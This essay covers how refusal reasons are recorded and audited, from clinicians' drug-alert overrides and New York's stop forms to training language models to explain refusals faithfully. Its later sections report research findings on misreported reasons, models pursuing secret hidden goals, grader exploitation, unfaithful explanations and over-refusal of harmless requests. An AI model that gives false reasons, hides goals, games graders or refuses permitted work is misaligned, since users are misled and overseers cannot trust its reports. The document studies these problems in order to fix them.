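Other comparisons are more favourable to lists. *What Can We Learn From Open Questions in Surveys?* (Silber, Zuell and Kuehnel, 2020) summarises early experiments that compared lists with open questions on job preferences, the most important problem facing the United States, and major world events since 1930. The results sometimes differed between formats, but both gave reasonable and informative data. In a 2003 online experiment, the two formats produced similar rankings of the problems facing the internet.

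These findings may conflict less than they seem to. If people whose answer is missing choose among the listed options in roughly the same proportions as everyone else, the ranking stays the same even though many individual answers are wrong. That might be enough for an auditor who only wants to know the most common grounds for refusal, but a refused user needs the code on her own record to be right.

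Letting people add to a list can improve it. Salganik describes a survey in which New York City's government started with 25 ideas for making the city greener and asked residents to choose between two at a time. Residents could also submit ideas, which joined the pool if officials approved them. Over about four months, 1,436 people cast 31,893 responses and submitted 464 ideas, and eight of the ten best-scoring ideas came from residents. There were many more residents' ideas than original ones, so this doesn't show that they were better on average, but a survey limited to the original 25 would have missed most of the ideas people liked best.

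A list of categories built from open answers can leave very few answers under "other". Silber and colleagues studied Germans who said before the 2013 federal election that they wouldn't vote, or afterwards that they hadn't. Interviewers asked for the most important reason, and trained coders sorted the answers into 38 categories, which the researchers grouped under four main headings and "other". Only 2.6% of the reasons given before the election and 4.5% of those given afterwards were under "other". A hurried employee or a language model might not do as well as trained coders with 38 categories.

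### What clinicians entered and what they did

Hospital prescribing software warns clinicians about dangerous drug combinations, and a clinician who overrides a warning often has to choose a reason. These reasons are unusually easy to check because the patient's chart records what happened next.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined 496 overrides in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The sample had eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so the results don't describe typical clinicians. The software had five reason codes: will monitor as recommended, will adjust the dose, patient has already tolerated the combination, no reasonable alternatives, and "other", which was supposed to come with an explanation.

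"Will monitor" was the most common reason, with 218 uses. The researchers reviewed the charts for 121 of these overrides, all of which they considered medically appropriate, and found that the clinician had done the monitoring in 43. The clinician had adjusted the dose in 21 of 35 "will adjust dose" overrides.

This doesn't prove that the codes were false when the clinicians chose them, since someone may have meant to order a blood test and forgotten. But "will monitor" is an easy code to pick because it is a promise, and the clinician doesn't need to have done anything yet. A refusal code such as "referred for human review" has the same weakness unless software creates the referral when someone selects it.

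Clinicians chose "other" 98 times and left the explanation blank in 80 of them. The charts suggested a possible reason in 70 of the 80. In 47, the patient had taken both drugs before, so "already tolerated" might well have fitted. A missing code therefore doesn't explain most of the blanks. The 18 written explanations were more useful. They included two reasons that the list had no code for: another clinician had recommended the drug (six cases), and the patient had stopped taking one of the two drugs (four cases).

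Clinicians elsewhere wrote even less. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Clinicians picked no reason for 37.7% of them and wrote text for fewer than 0.5%. Of the 13,461 texts, 9,158 were nonsense such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". At another hospital, clinicians entered text for 0.6% of alerts and chose no reason for 13% of overrides, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*.

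The most common code in the Saudi hospitals, used for 43.3% of overrides, was "physician approved override". It is true but only repeats that the override happened. A refusal code called "request declined by policy" would have the same defect, and frequent use of it would make the records look complete.

### The New York stop form

New York's police used tick-box reasons on a far larger scale. Officers made 4.4 million street stops between January 2004 and June 2012 and were supposed to complete a UF-250 form after each. The law required reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts suggesting that the person was involved in a crime. Officers could show this mostly by ticking boxes on the form, such as "Furtive Movements" or "Fits Description".

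In *Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al* (2013), the trial judge, Scheindlin, found the city liable for unconstitutional stops. She relied heavily on an analysis of the forms officers filled in, by the criminologist Jeffrey Fagan, the plaintiffs' expert. Officers had ticked "High Crime Area" on roughly 55% of the forms, and Fagan showed that the rate was about the same however much crime was reported in the area. The city replied that a single building can have a lot of crime in an otherwise quiet district. Scheindlin accepted that this happens but not that it could explain such a constant rate. If officers tick a box equally often in safe and dangerous places, a reader can't use the tick to tell which kind of place it was.

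Officers ticked "Furtive Movements" on about 42% of forms. Stops were less likely to end in an arrest when they had ticked it, and the same was true of "High Crime Area". During one sample quarter, one officer ticked the same four boxes on 99% of his forms.

Officers could tick as many boxes as they liked, and the average number rose over time, with the more subjective boxes accounting for much of the increase. Scheindlin thought officers might simply have learned to make the forms look better. Allowing multiple selections lets an honest reporter give every ground, but a careless or defensive one can pile up weak reasons until they look like a strong case.

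"Other" was ticked on about 26% of forms. Fagan classified each stop as apparently justified, apparently unjustified or impossible to judge from the form. Under his rules, a stop with "other" ticked could never count as apparently unjustified on the boxes alone. He counted about 198,000 apparently unjustified stops this way. A later total of 219,814 appears to take into account what officers had written beside "other", so reading the text seems to have added roughly 22,000. Scheindlin thought the true number was likely far higher.

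The tick boxes failed in this case, but Fagan could only find the failure because the reasons were recorded as codes. The court needed weeks to hear evidence on 19 stops, whereas he could compare millions of ticks with crime figures and arrest rates. The same habits would have been much harder to prove from 4.4 million handwritten paragraphs.

Scheindlin's *Opinion and Order* (2013), which sets out the remedies, kept the boxes but ordered the police to simplify them and add a section where officers explain each stop in their own words. An expert witness had testified that the explanation would generally take no more than three lines. Officers had to justify a frisk separately from the stop, since suspecting someone of a crime isn't the same as suspecting that he is armed. Officers who ticked a vague box also had to answer a specific question about it, such as how large the "high crime area"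 was and why they believed the suspected crime was common there.

An appeals court later removed Scheindlin from the case but didn't change her findings, and the parties settled the appeal before a ruling on its merits, according to *Stop and Frisk*, a chapter on the law and research.

Better forms didn't ensure that police supervisors reviewed them critically. For CUNY ISLG's *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025), retired judges watched body-camera footage from spring 2022 and read the paperwork. The judges found that 117 of 1,178 reported stops lacked reasonable suspicion, while police supervisors had found 11. Officers also filed no report for 23% of the people they stopped in encounters they had recorded as stops.

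NYPD Monitor's *Monitor's Thirtieth Report* (2026) gives higher compliance rates for the third quarter of 2025, at 94% for stops, 81% for frisks and 74% for searches. The monitor's audits and the judges' study used different samples, so the figures don't form a trend. In October 2026, the NYPD Monitor still described unreported stops as a persistent and significant problem, which no reason field design can help with because nobody records the decision.

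### Four things "other" can mean

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of classification systems such as the international list of diseases, Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argue that any set of categories makes some things visible and hides others. A residual category hides things particularly well because its cases look like one small group in a table of results, even though they may share nothing except that the list's designers gave them no code. Its contents also depend on the list's other categories. When the EU dropped its category for pornography, for example, that material moved into the catch-all category.

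The Harvard clinicians' "other" category contained recommendations from colleagues, drugs that patients had stopped taking, and 80 blank entries. The researchers had to open the charts to find out what any of them meant. A service can avoid much of this work by splitting "other" into four codes.

| Code | When it applies | What must come with it | What a sudden rise suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None fits | The ground is known, but no code covers it | A short explanation | The list needs a new code |
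| Several fit | Two or more codes describe the same ground | The codes that fit | Definitions overlap |
| Unknown | Nobody can say what the ground was | The component that made the decision | Poor logging |
| Withheld | The service knows the ground but won't tell this reader | The true ground, in a restricted record | A change in what the service discloses |

"Several fit" is for a single ground that matches more than one code because their definitions overlap, and it shouldn't be used when there were several grounds. "Biosecurity" and "misuse", for instance, may both describe a single worry about a toxin. If an operator has also banned the subject, there are two grounds, and the record should list both. If a service often uses "several fit", it should merge the overlapping codes or write a rule for choosing between them.

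Surveys already keep some of these cases apart. The German study used "other" for reasons outside the main headings and separately counted people who gave no answer (4.1% before the election and 7.6% after it). Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), on Schuman and Presser's later book about their experiments, recommends a "don't know" option when a survey is meant to collect informed opinion, so that people with no opinion don't have to make one up. A component with no record of the ground is in much the same position as those people.

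A service should decide separately for each reader whether to replace a reason with "withheld". A user may not be allowed to know which words set off a weapons filter, but an auditor should be able to look them up. If the service stored only "withheld", nobody could check later whether it had a real reason. The code can also leak information. If a service uses it only for requests about biological weapons, anyone who sees it can infer that the reason involves biological weapons, so the service would need to use it for a wider range of subjects.

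### Main reasons and separate fields

A record that allows several reasons should also mark the main one. Otherwise, a program that has to choose a single next step may act on the wrong reason, and readers may mistake a padded list for a thorough one. The German interviewers asked for only one reason, but the answers of 198 people who didn't plan to vote still fell under the five headings 230 times. People with two reasons will often give both even when asked for one, so it makes sense to store both and ask which mattered more.

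Sometimes there is no main reason, because each reason would have been enough alone. The record can show this with a yes or no beside each reason, and the service can publish a rule for which reason comes first. One sensible rule is to start with any reason the user can't change, so that someone whose operator has banned the subject doesn't waste time adding details to her request.

Facts other than the reason need their own fields. "Cyber" describes a subject, "classifier" describes what made the decision, and "refused" describes the outcome. If one list mixes the three, a reporter has to choose between answers to different questions. The lenders' sample form avoids this problem because every line on it is a reason for denial.

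RefusalBench, the May 2026 benchmark of biology requests by Weidener and colleagues, records how a model responded and why on two separate scales. The first has five levels, from full compliance to a direct refusal or no usable response. The second has 16 reason codes. Eight cover the main reasons the researchers expected in scientific work, such as misuse, legality, lack of information and a claim that the model can't do the task. Seven cover less central reasons, such as privacy and copyright. The last is "other", for replies that fit nowhere else, and the researchers flag it for spot checks.

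Keeping the scales separate is useful when a model gives partial help. Nine models often gave partial help with the riskiest requests, and 175 of 540 such replies had a safety-related reason code. Collecting reasons only after refusals would have missed all 175 codes.

However, the list has no code for a refusal that gives no reason. A judge reading "I can't assist with that" has to choose "other", treat the sentence as a claim of inability, or assume a safety policy. Three of the main codes also overlap, and the results give a single most common reason for each refusal. The judges' agreement score, which averages 0.887 out of 1, measures how consistently they placed replies on the five-level scale, not whether they agreed on the reasons.

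A field recording what made each decision would also have helped. Without one, the researchers had to warn readers that their refusal rates for Anthropic's models describe the whole service and not the model alone. If the records of filtered replies had included "decided by: filter, reason: unknown", anyone could have counted those replies separately.

Weidener and colleagues gave every model the same short instruction, which had no rules about what to refuse, so they did not need a code such as "operator rule". A company that copied their list into a hospital assistant would need one from the start. Effortmark recommends starting with open questions and testing a lot. For a refusal list, that would mean reading a few hundred of the service's own refusals before writing any codes.

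### Getting free text worth reading

Free text next to a code often just repeats the code. A person who has ticked "cyber" and must then fill in a text box will probably write something about cyber harm, whatever the actual reason was. This tendency is inherent in language models because each word they write depends on the words before it. If the record starts with "cyber", the model is likely to justify that code in the rest of the record.

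Silber and colleagues describe a similar risk in surveys. Someone may answer a closed question without much thought, then invent a reason when the interviewer asks why. In their data, the answers to closed questions were related to the reasons people gave, so not all of the reasons were invented.

A simple precaution is to write the explanation before choosing the code. The service can then give the explanation, without the code, to a second person or model and ask which code fits. If the two choices often differ, either the definitions are unclear or people are choosing codes for reasons they didn't write down. Support for this order comes more from reasoning than from direct tests with refusal codes, and the order can't correct a wrong explanation. The precaution also doesn't apply to a classifier that works from scores, since its code should come directly from the threshold that the request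 crossed.

The explanation should also be written when the decision is made. In the German surveys, selfish parties made up 30.4% of the reasons people gave for planning not to vote, but 10.5% of the reasons non-voters gave after the election. Circumstances such as illness or lack of time rose from 10.0% to 26.5%. Some of the change may be because the two surveys questioned different people. Still, the reason for a decision someone expects to make can differ a lot from the reason for the actual decision, so a stock sentence written months before a refusal may not give the actual reason for it.

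Requiring text prevents blank entries but does not prevent filler such as "CCCC". A specific question works better than an empty box because it is harder to answer with filler. Scheindlin's questions about the size of the high-crime area are a good model, and Norway's electronic death certificates similarly prompt doctors for a more specific diagnosis. For "none fits", a service could ask which fact in the request would have to change for the request to be accepted.

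Free text can also turn into an unofficial list. Fagan and Geller (2015), in *Following the Script*, found that the grounds New York officers recorded had become shared "scripts of suspicion", which varied with the suspect's race and the neighbourhood. *Whack-A-Mole Reasonable Suspicion* reports that after sustained criticism of "furtive movements" and similar terms, police began to write about "blading", which can mean looking back at an officer while walking away, standing as if hiding a weapon, or standing as if about to attack. If a vague code is removed, equally vague reasons may appear in the free text, where they are harder to count.

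Spot checks can catch this if the checker has something to compare the record with. If 5% of a service's records give a wrong reason, a random check of 59 records has a 95% chance of including at least one, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. But the checker also has to recognise that the reason is wrong. The New York supervisors found 11 unjustified stops where the judges found 117, so at best they recognised about one in ten. At that rate, a checker would need about 600 records for the same chance of catching a wrong reason. The judges had video. For a refusal, the checker could use the classifier's log, the operator's instructions or a rerun of the request with one thing changed.

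The checks should cover the most often used codes as well as "other". RefusalBench flags only its catch-all, but in New York the least reliable reasons included the two that officers ticked most often. A code that someone uses on 99% of forms is worth reviewing even if each form seems fine.

When the same explanation keeps appearing under "none fits", the list should get a new code. A service might review these texts every month and add a code for any reason that accounts for more than a tenth of them. In the worked example with a hundred refusals, half of the 40 cases under "other" involved doubt about the user's purpose, so the service would add a code for that first. If the service keeps the original text, it can recode the older cases and avoid an artificial jump in its figures.

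This works only if people write something. Clinicians explained 18 of 98 uses of "other" in the Harvard study, and those 18 may not resemble the rest. A service with the same problem could pick 50 blank records at random and look up the grounds in its logs, much as Slight and colleagues did with the charts. That sample would represent the missing codes better than the few comments people wrote.

### One refusal, recorded two ways

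Suppose the hospital administrator asks her assistant for the script again, and this time the assistant itself declines, with no classifier involved. It declines because the software company has told it not to write scripts for live servers, and because her request doesn't say who is responsible for the servers. Either reason alone would have been enough. In the first version of the record, the assistant has to choose from "cyber", "bio" and "general harms".

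| Field | Fixed-list record | Improved record |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Refused | Refused, with no partial answer |
| Decided by | (no field) | The assistant |
| Rule set by | (no field) | The software company |
| Explanation, written first | (no field) | "Scripts for live servers are not allowed here, and the request doesn't say who runs the servers." |
| Main reason | Cyber | Operator rule |
| Other reasons | (no field) | Missing information |
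| Enough alone? | (no field) | Yes for both |
| Evidence for the reasons | (no field) | The assistant's own account, and the rule in its instructions; not yet tested |
| Withheld from the user | (no field) | Nothing |
| Version of the list | (no field) | November 2026 |

The first record is false, though nobody was careless. The service can use the second record to tell her that the software company doesn't let this assistant provide scripts for live servers, and that adding details won't change that. She can then ask her IT department or the company for the script.

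The evidence field is included because a model's account of its own refusal is often incomplete. Anyone with access to the instructions can confirm that they contain the operator's rule, but not that the rule caused the refusal. The company could test this by rerunning the request with each ground removed in turn and then with both removed, and replace "not yet tested" with the date of the test.

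Most of these fields take very little work to fill in. The service's software already has the outcome, the component that replied, whose instructions were in force and the version of the list, so the assistant only has to write one sentence and choose two codes. The user needs to see only the reasons and what she can do about them, while the auditor can see the whole record.

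## Training models to give accurate reasons or say they are withholding them

Even in the improved record, the assistant has to write a sentence about why it declined, and its training affects what it writes. Developers score a model's replies and adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. If false reasons score well, the model will learn to give them.

### What the grader can check

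Suppose the software company trains the hospital's assistant on 100 refused requests for security scripts. The operator's ban on scripts caused 60 of the refusals, and the security content caused the other 40. The company could grade the assistant's reason codes in three ways:

- A program checks that the code is on the list.
- An annotator reads the request and picks a code, and the grader compares the two. Every request mentions security flaws, so the annotator always picks "cyber".
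- A tester changes the input, for instance by lifting the ban, and checks whether the stated reason predicted what the assistant did next.

| What the assistant reports | Points for a listed code | Points for matching the annotator | Points for predicting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cyber" every time | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| The actual ground | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| "Reason withheld" every time | 100 | 0 | 0 |

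Training on the annotator's labels would teach the assistant to make 60 false reports. A more careful annotator wouldn't help, because the request doesn't show the operator's instructions. Testing reports by changing the input rewards the assistant for giving the actual reason, but not for honestly saying that it is withholding one. A company that wants its assistant to withhold some reasons has to reward that honesty separately.

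Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested the effect of training with a grader that sees only the text of a reply. They asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to choose "his" or "her" for a sentence that mentioned someone's occupation, and told it not to rely on stereotypes. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the stereotypical answer only when it could see the occupation and its explanation didn't mention using it. Training on the preferences of one reward model (a model that scores replies as a human judge might) raised the share of unfaithful explanations from 13.7% to 20.8%. Training with a second reward model did not raise it.

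To fix this, they gave the reward model evidence about the decision. They reran each prompt with the occupation replaced by a neutral word. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original reply admitting the use of stereotypes before the reward model scored it. With the first reward model, this cut the share of unfaithful replies to between 10.7% and 12.3%, depending on the version. In a second task, the model had to solve algebra problems without using a solution included in the prompt. One version helped a little there and the other didn't. The method can improve faithfulness, but partly by discouraging the model from using the forbidden information at all.

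*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found a similar preference in GPT-4o, which tended to score replies that had followed a hint, such as a professor's opinion, higher when they didn't mention the hint. This is indirect evidence, because the researchers had no access to the reward models that companies use. DeepSeek-R1, whose training mostly rewarded correct final answers, described the professor's influence in 59% of the cases where that influence had changed its answer, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's ordinary model. This difference fits the idea that grading explanations for how they read makes them less accurate, though the two models' training also differed in other ways.

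### Rewarding reasons that predict behaviour

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turned the test of changing one factor into a training reward. They inserted a random word or a hint into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. The reward for each explanation was

r = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise

where I is 1 if the insertion changed the answer and M is 1 if the explanation mentioned it. The model therefore earned a point for mentioning an insertion that mattered or for leaving out one that didn't.

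In two 8-billion-parameter models, the correlation between an insertion's influence and the model's mention of it rose from near zero to 0.66 and 0.61 for hints, and to 0.54 and 0.40 for random words. The models' explanations became more faithful, at least for single insertions, but skill with one kind of insertion mostly didn't carry over to the other.

The researchers also trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became much better at this, but they still often wrote in their explanations that the insertion had no effect. So a model may be able to detect that an operator's ban affected its decision and still write "cyber" as its reason.

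A model could try to game this reward by mentioning every insertion or never mentioning any. Cheah and colleagues balanced the training examples so that either strategy would earn only half the points. A model could also copy large parts of the prompt into its explanation, but they found no significant increase in copying. Explanations did become shorter, especially when the model detected no influence. Shorter explanations are less likely to include false mentions, but they may give readers too little information.

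Changing the decision to fit the explanation is harder to prevent. The hospital's assistant could refuse every question about servers and report "I don't help with servers". That reason would predict its behaviour perfectly, but the assistant would be nearly useless to the administrator. Cheah and colleagues warn of a milder version in their own results. They measured influence only once, before training, so some of the gain may have come from decisions shifting to match those measurements.

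In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model for written reasoning that helped a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. On one set of logic questions with planted hints, the share of hint-driven answers that the second model could detect rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and said she thought it wasn't. After training, the model still deferred to her opinion, but it now admitted this and wrote that it would normally answer "Yes".

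The gains were much smaller for ordinary changes, such as asking the same question about something else. Prediction accuracy rose by about 2 points, and in two of the four datasets it rose because the answers had become more predictable. Training also did little for hints *against* an answer, where a score combining detections and false alarms rose from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favour. That could be a problem for refusals, since an operator's ban is a reason against doing something, though the study's hints were notes marking an answer as wrong.

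In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to say whether a refusal would change if the system prompt no longer gave the user's role, such as teacher or novelist. They ran each request with and without the role and used the results as training labels. But training also changes a model's behaviour, so the labels can go out of date. Where the old labels disagreed with the trained model's behaviour, its explanations matched its current behaviour 63% of the time, which is modestly better than an even split and good evidence that the model wasn't just repeating its labels. The effect disappeared when they removed a part of the training that kept the model's behaviour close to the original.

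In that experiment, the question named the factor, and the model only had to judge whether it mattered. A model explaining an ordinary refusal has to find the factor itself, and labels for that are harder to make. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats fully faithful explanations as unavailable, so it trains on approximations, such as the single word that most influenced a model's prediction.

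### Rationales and rebuttals

Developers can also change the refusals in the training examples. *Refuse without Refusal* fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 256 safety examples mixed with ordinary ones. In one version of the safety examples, each refusal opened with a stock statement such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by a rationale. Another version had only the rationale.

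Without the stock statement, Llama 3.1 answered 71% of one set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 39%. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% in one set and rose from 2% to 6% in another. The statement's wording wasn't the only problem, since the model answered only 44% of the harmless questions when every rationale opened with "Thank you for asking!"

Training on rationales made the explanations more detailed, but the researchers didn't test whether the rationales were the real reasons. It may also indirectly reduce the number of inaccurate explanations, because a model that refuses fewer harmless requests has fewer refusals to explain. For example, when asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained with stock statements refused, saying the answer could cause harm, while the model trained only on rationales explained how to do it.

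Dropping the statement can make it unclear that the model is refusing. When someone asked how to blow up a house, the rationale-only model replied that doing so was illegal and dangerous, but in the quoted part of the reply, it never says it won't help. Moving the statement to the end of the refusal is a possible compromise. With that order, Llama answered 60% of the harmless questions.

In an earlier study, *Rethinking Harmless Refusals When Fine-Tuning Foundation Models*, Pop, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of wording a refusal. They put four GPT-4 variants into role-plays about dishonest car sales, housing discrimination and insider trading. They inserted either a polite refusal or a rebuttal that affirmed an ethical principle and rebuked the request, then prompted the model to continue. Rebuttals eliminated the unwanted behaviour in three of the four models, while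 polite refusals were much less effective.

Inserting replies that the researchers had written improved the model's later conduct and made the tone firmer, but it didn't test whether the model's own explanations were accurate. In the same study's housing role-play, one model wrote that it had to ignore the customer's race and then discriminated anyway, so an ethical explanation can be weak evidence of what a model will do. A rebuke is also a poor default for someone like the hospital administrator, who had done nothing wrong.

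### Training models to admit what they did

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the model answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. The original and trained models were then given long tasks with a hidden, undesirable goal and told to keep that goal secret. When asked directly, the original model never admitted to the goal, while the trained model nearly always did, and false admissions were rare (an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect).

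Training clearly improved the fidelity of the model's reports about its instructions. The model reported what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded, but it pursued the hidden goals about as often as before. For refusals, such training might help a model admit that it had followed an operator's rule, since that rule is also in its instructions. It might also make the model reveal instructions that an operator has good reason to keep private, though the study didn't test this. A developer would have to teach the model the difference between "I have no such instruction" and "I have an instruction I can't discuss".

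OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to keep the reward for a model's answer from distorting the model's report on that answer. After answering, a version of GPT-5 Thinking wrote a "confession" that listed the instructions it should have followed and whether it had followed each one. A separate reward model scored the confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admitted in it lowered the answer's score.

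In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those with no violation, so if the model had broken instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess more than a fifth of its violations. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. In another experiment, the model learned to exploit a weak grader in its main answers while its confessions became more accurate.

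These results show that the model reported more accurately whether it had followed instructions, but not whether it can explain why it refused. Still, the separate reward would suit refusals well. A model could admit that it had refused because of one alarming word without losing points for the refusal, and the service could keep that admission in a record that only auditors can read.

### What developers ask of their models

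OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution both ask models to be open about declining but allow them to withhold some reasons. The constitution asks Claude to tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. Operators can't override this. Claude also shouldn't give a deliberately worse answer while pretending to do its best, because a user who gets such an answer doesn't know to ask for a reason.

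Under either document, giving a wrong category to hide the right one would normally be dishonest. The main exception is OpenAI's provision for lying as a last resort.

### The case for keeping a reason back

A detailed reason can help someone get around a safeguard. If a service shows which phrase triggered its weapons filter, a person seeking the dangerous answer can change that phrase and try again. An operator's instructions may also contain a legitimate secret, such as the name of an unannounced product.

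Giving a reason can also imply that an innocent user meant harm. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* found that refusals typically include a negative judgement of the request and do little to soften it. The hospital administrator might reasonably prefer a refusal with no reason to one that suggests she was planning an attack.

These are good arguments for withholding details but weaker ones for withholding the category. An attacker learns much less from "cyber" than from the triggering phrase, and the administrator can still use the category to look for a tool approved for security work. The service can avoid accusing her by describing its filter instead of her motives, for example by saying that the filter sometimes blocks ordinary security questions.

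When even the category would reveal too much, the model can truthfully say "declined, reason withheld" instead of giving a false category. The administrator may be annoyed, but she won't spend an afternoon fixing the wrong thing. If a service sometimes gives false categories to protect secrets, users also have less reason to believe its accurate ones.

### When withholding gives the secret away

Suppose employees ask a company's AI personnel assistant whether particular colleagues are under investigation. If it answers "no" for most people and "I can't discuss that" for one, the refusal reveals that this person is under investigation. Making up a different excuse for that person would be a lie, and it might not fool someone who had asked about several colleagues. The assistant should decline all such questions, even when the answer is no. It can then give its real reason, "I don't discuss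 investigations", because that rule applies whether or not the person is under investigation.

This is harder when the service can't refuse a whole subject. Suppose it refuses 1,000 requests a day, 20 of them under a confidential rule. If it marks only those 20 "reason withheld", users can tell that the confidential rule applied. If it also withholds the reason for 180 of the other 980 refusals, only 10% of the refusals marked this way fall under the confidential rule. But 180 people a day then lose an explanation they could have used.

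Choosing those 180 at random each day would not protect the secret well from someone who repeated a request. The service would withhold its reason for a confidential refusal every time, but it would withhold its reason for an ordinary one three times in a row only about 0.6% of the time. The service should therefore withhold reasons for a fixed, wider range of subjects. Even that can fail if people learn which of those subjects are ordinary.

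There may be rare cases where a lie would protect a secret and an honest refusal wouldn't. OpenAI's exception allows for these cases, but it doesn't justify a false category in the service's own records.

Training also has to keep the model from withholding reasons by default. If "reason withheld" always earned some points and a wrong reason earned none, a model might withhold whenever explaining was difficult. The grader could instead give credit for withholding only when a written rule allowed it and the model had recorded its real reason for auditors. The company would still need to test a sample of those recorded reasons by changing the input.

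### When the model doesn't know

Sometimes the model has no accurate reason to give or withhold. Even when the refusal came from the model rather than a classifier, the model may be unable to identify what caused it.

Research on models' internal activity suggests that models often have something specific to report. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that removing the direction for safety refusals stopped most of those refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. The paper concludes that these remaining refusals rely partly on other components. This doesn't show that a model can describe the difference between these refusals and safety refusals.

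In some models, written reasoning may provide better evidence of why a model refused. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025), a chat model that doesn't reason in writing must decide whether to refuse before it produces its first word. The paper found that in four open reasoning models, the written reasoning influenced the decision. In some of these models, small differences in the opening sentence of the reasoning could determine whether the model refused. An explanation could draw on the written reasoning, though it might not reveal why the model began with that sentence.

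Models can often predict whether they will refuse. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) reports a sensitivity score (d′) of 2.4 to 3.5, where 0 means a model can't distinguish requests it would refuse from those it would answer. Near the boundary between the two, the score fell by 40% to 75%. Users may need explanations most here, because a small change to the request could alter the result. Predicting a refusal is also easier than explaining it, since a model can confidently predict a refusal without being able to identify which of two grounds matters.

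Later training can make self-reports less reliable too. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) finds that models' descriptions of themselves no longer match their behaviour after fine-tuning on some subjects. A service that has tested its model's stated reasons should therefore test them again after an update.

When a model doesn't know its ground, it should say so, and a suitable reward can encourage this. Suppose a correct reason earns 1 point, "I'm not sure why" earns 0, and a wrong reason loses 3. If p is the probability that the model's reason is correct, giving it earns

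p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points on average. That is more than 0 only when p is above 0.75, so a model that can judge its own accuracy would do best to give a reason only above that level. With no penalty for wrong reasons, it would do best to guess every time. The penalty should depend on how much harm a wrong reason does, and a false suggestion of wrongdoing deserves a larger one than a false report of missing information.

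Expressions of uncertainty can become stock phrases as easily as "I can't assist with that". Testers can check for this by changing the inputs and measuring how often the model's stated reasons prove accurate. About 80% of the reasons it gives with 80% confidence should pass this test.

The model can also separate what it can observe from what it infers. The hospital's assistant could write, "My instructions don't allow scripts for live servers. That is probably why I declined, but I can't be certain." The administrator would then know which rule to ask the software company about, even if that rule didn't cause the refusal.
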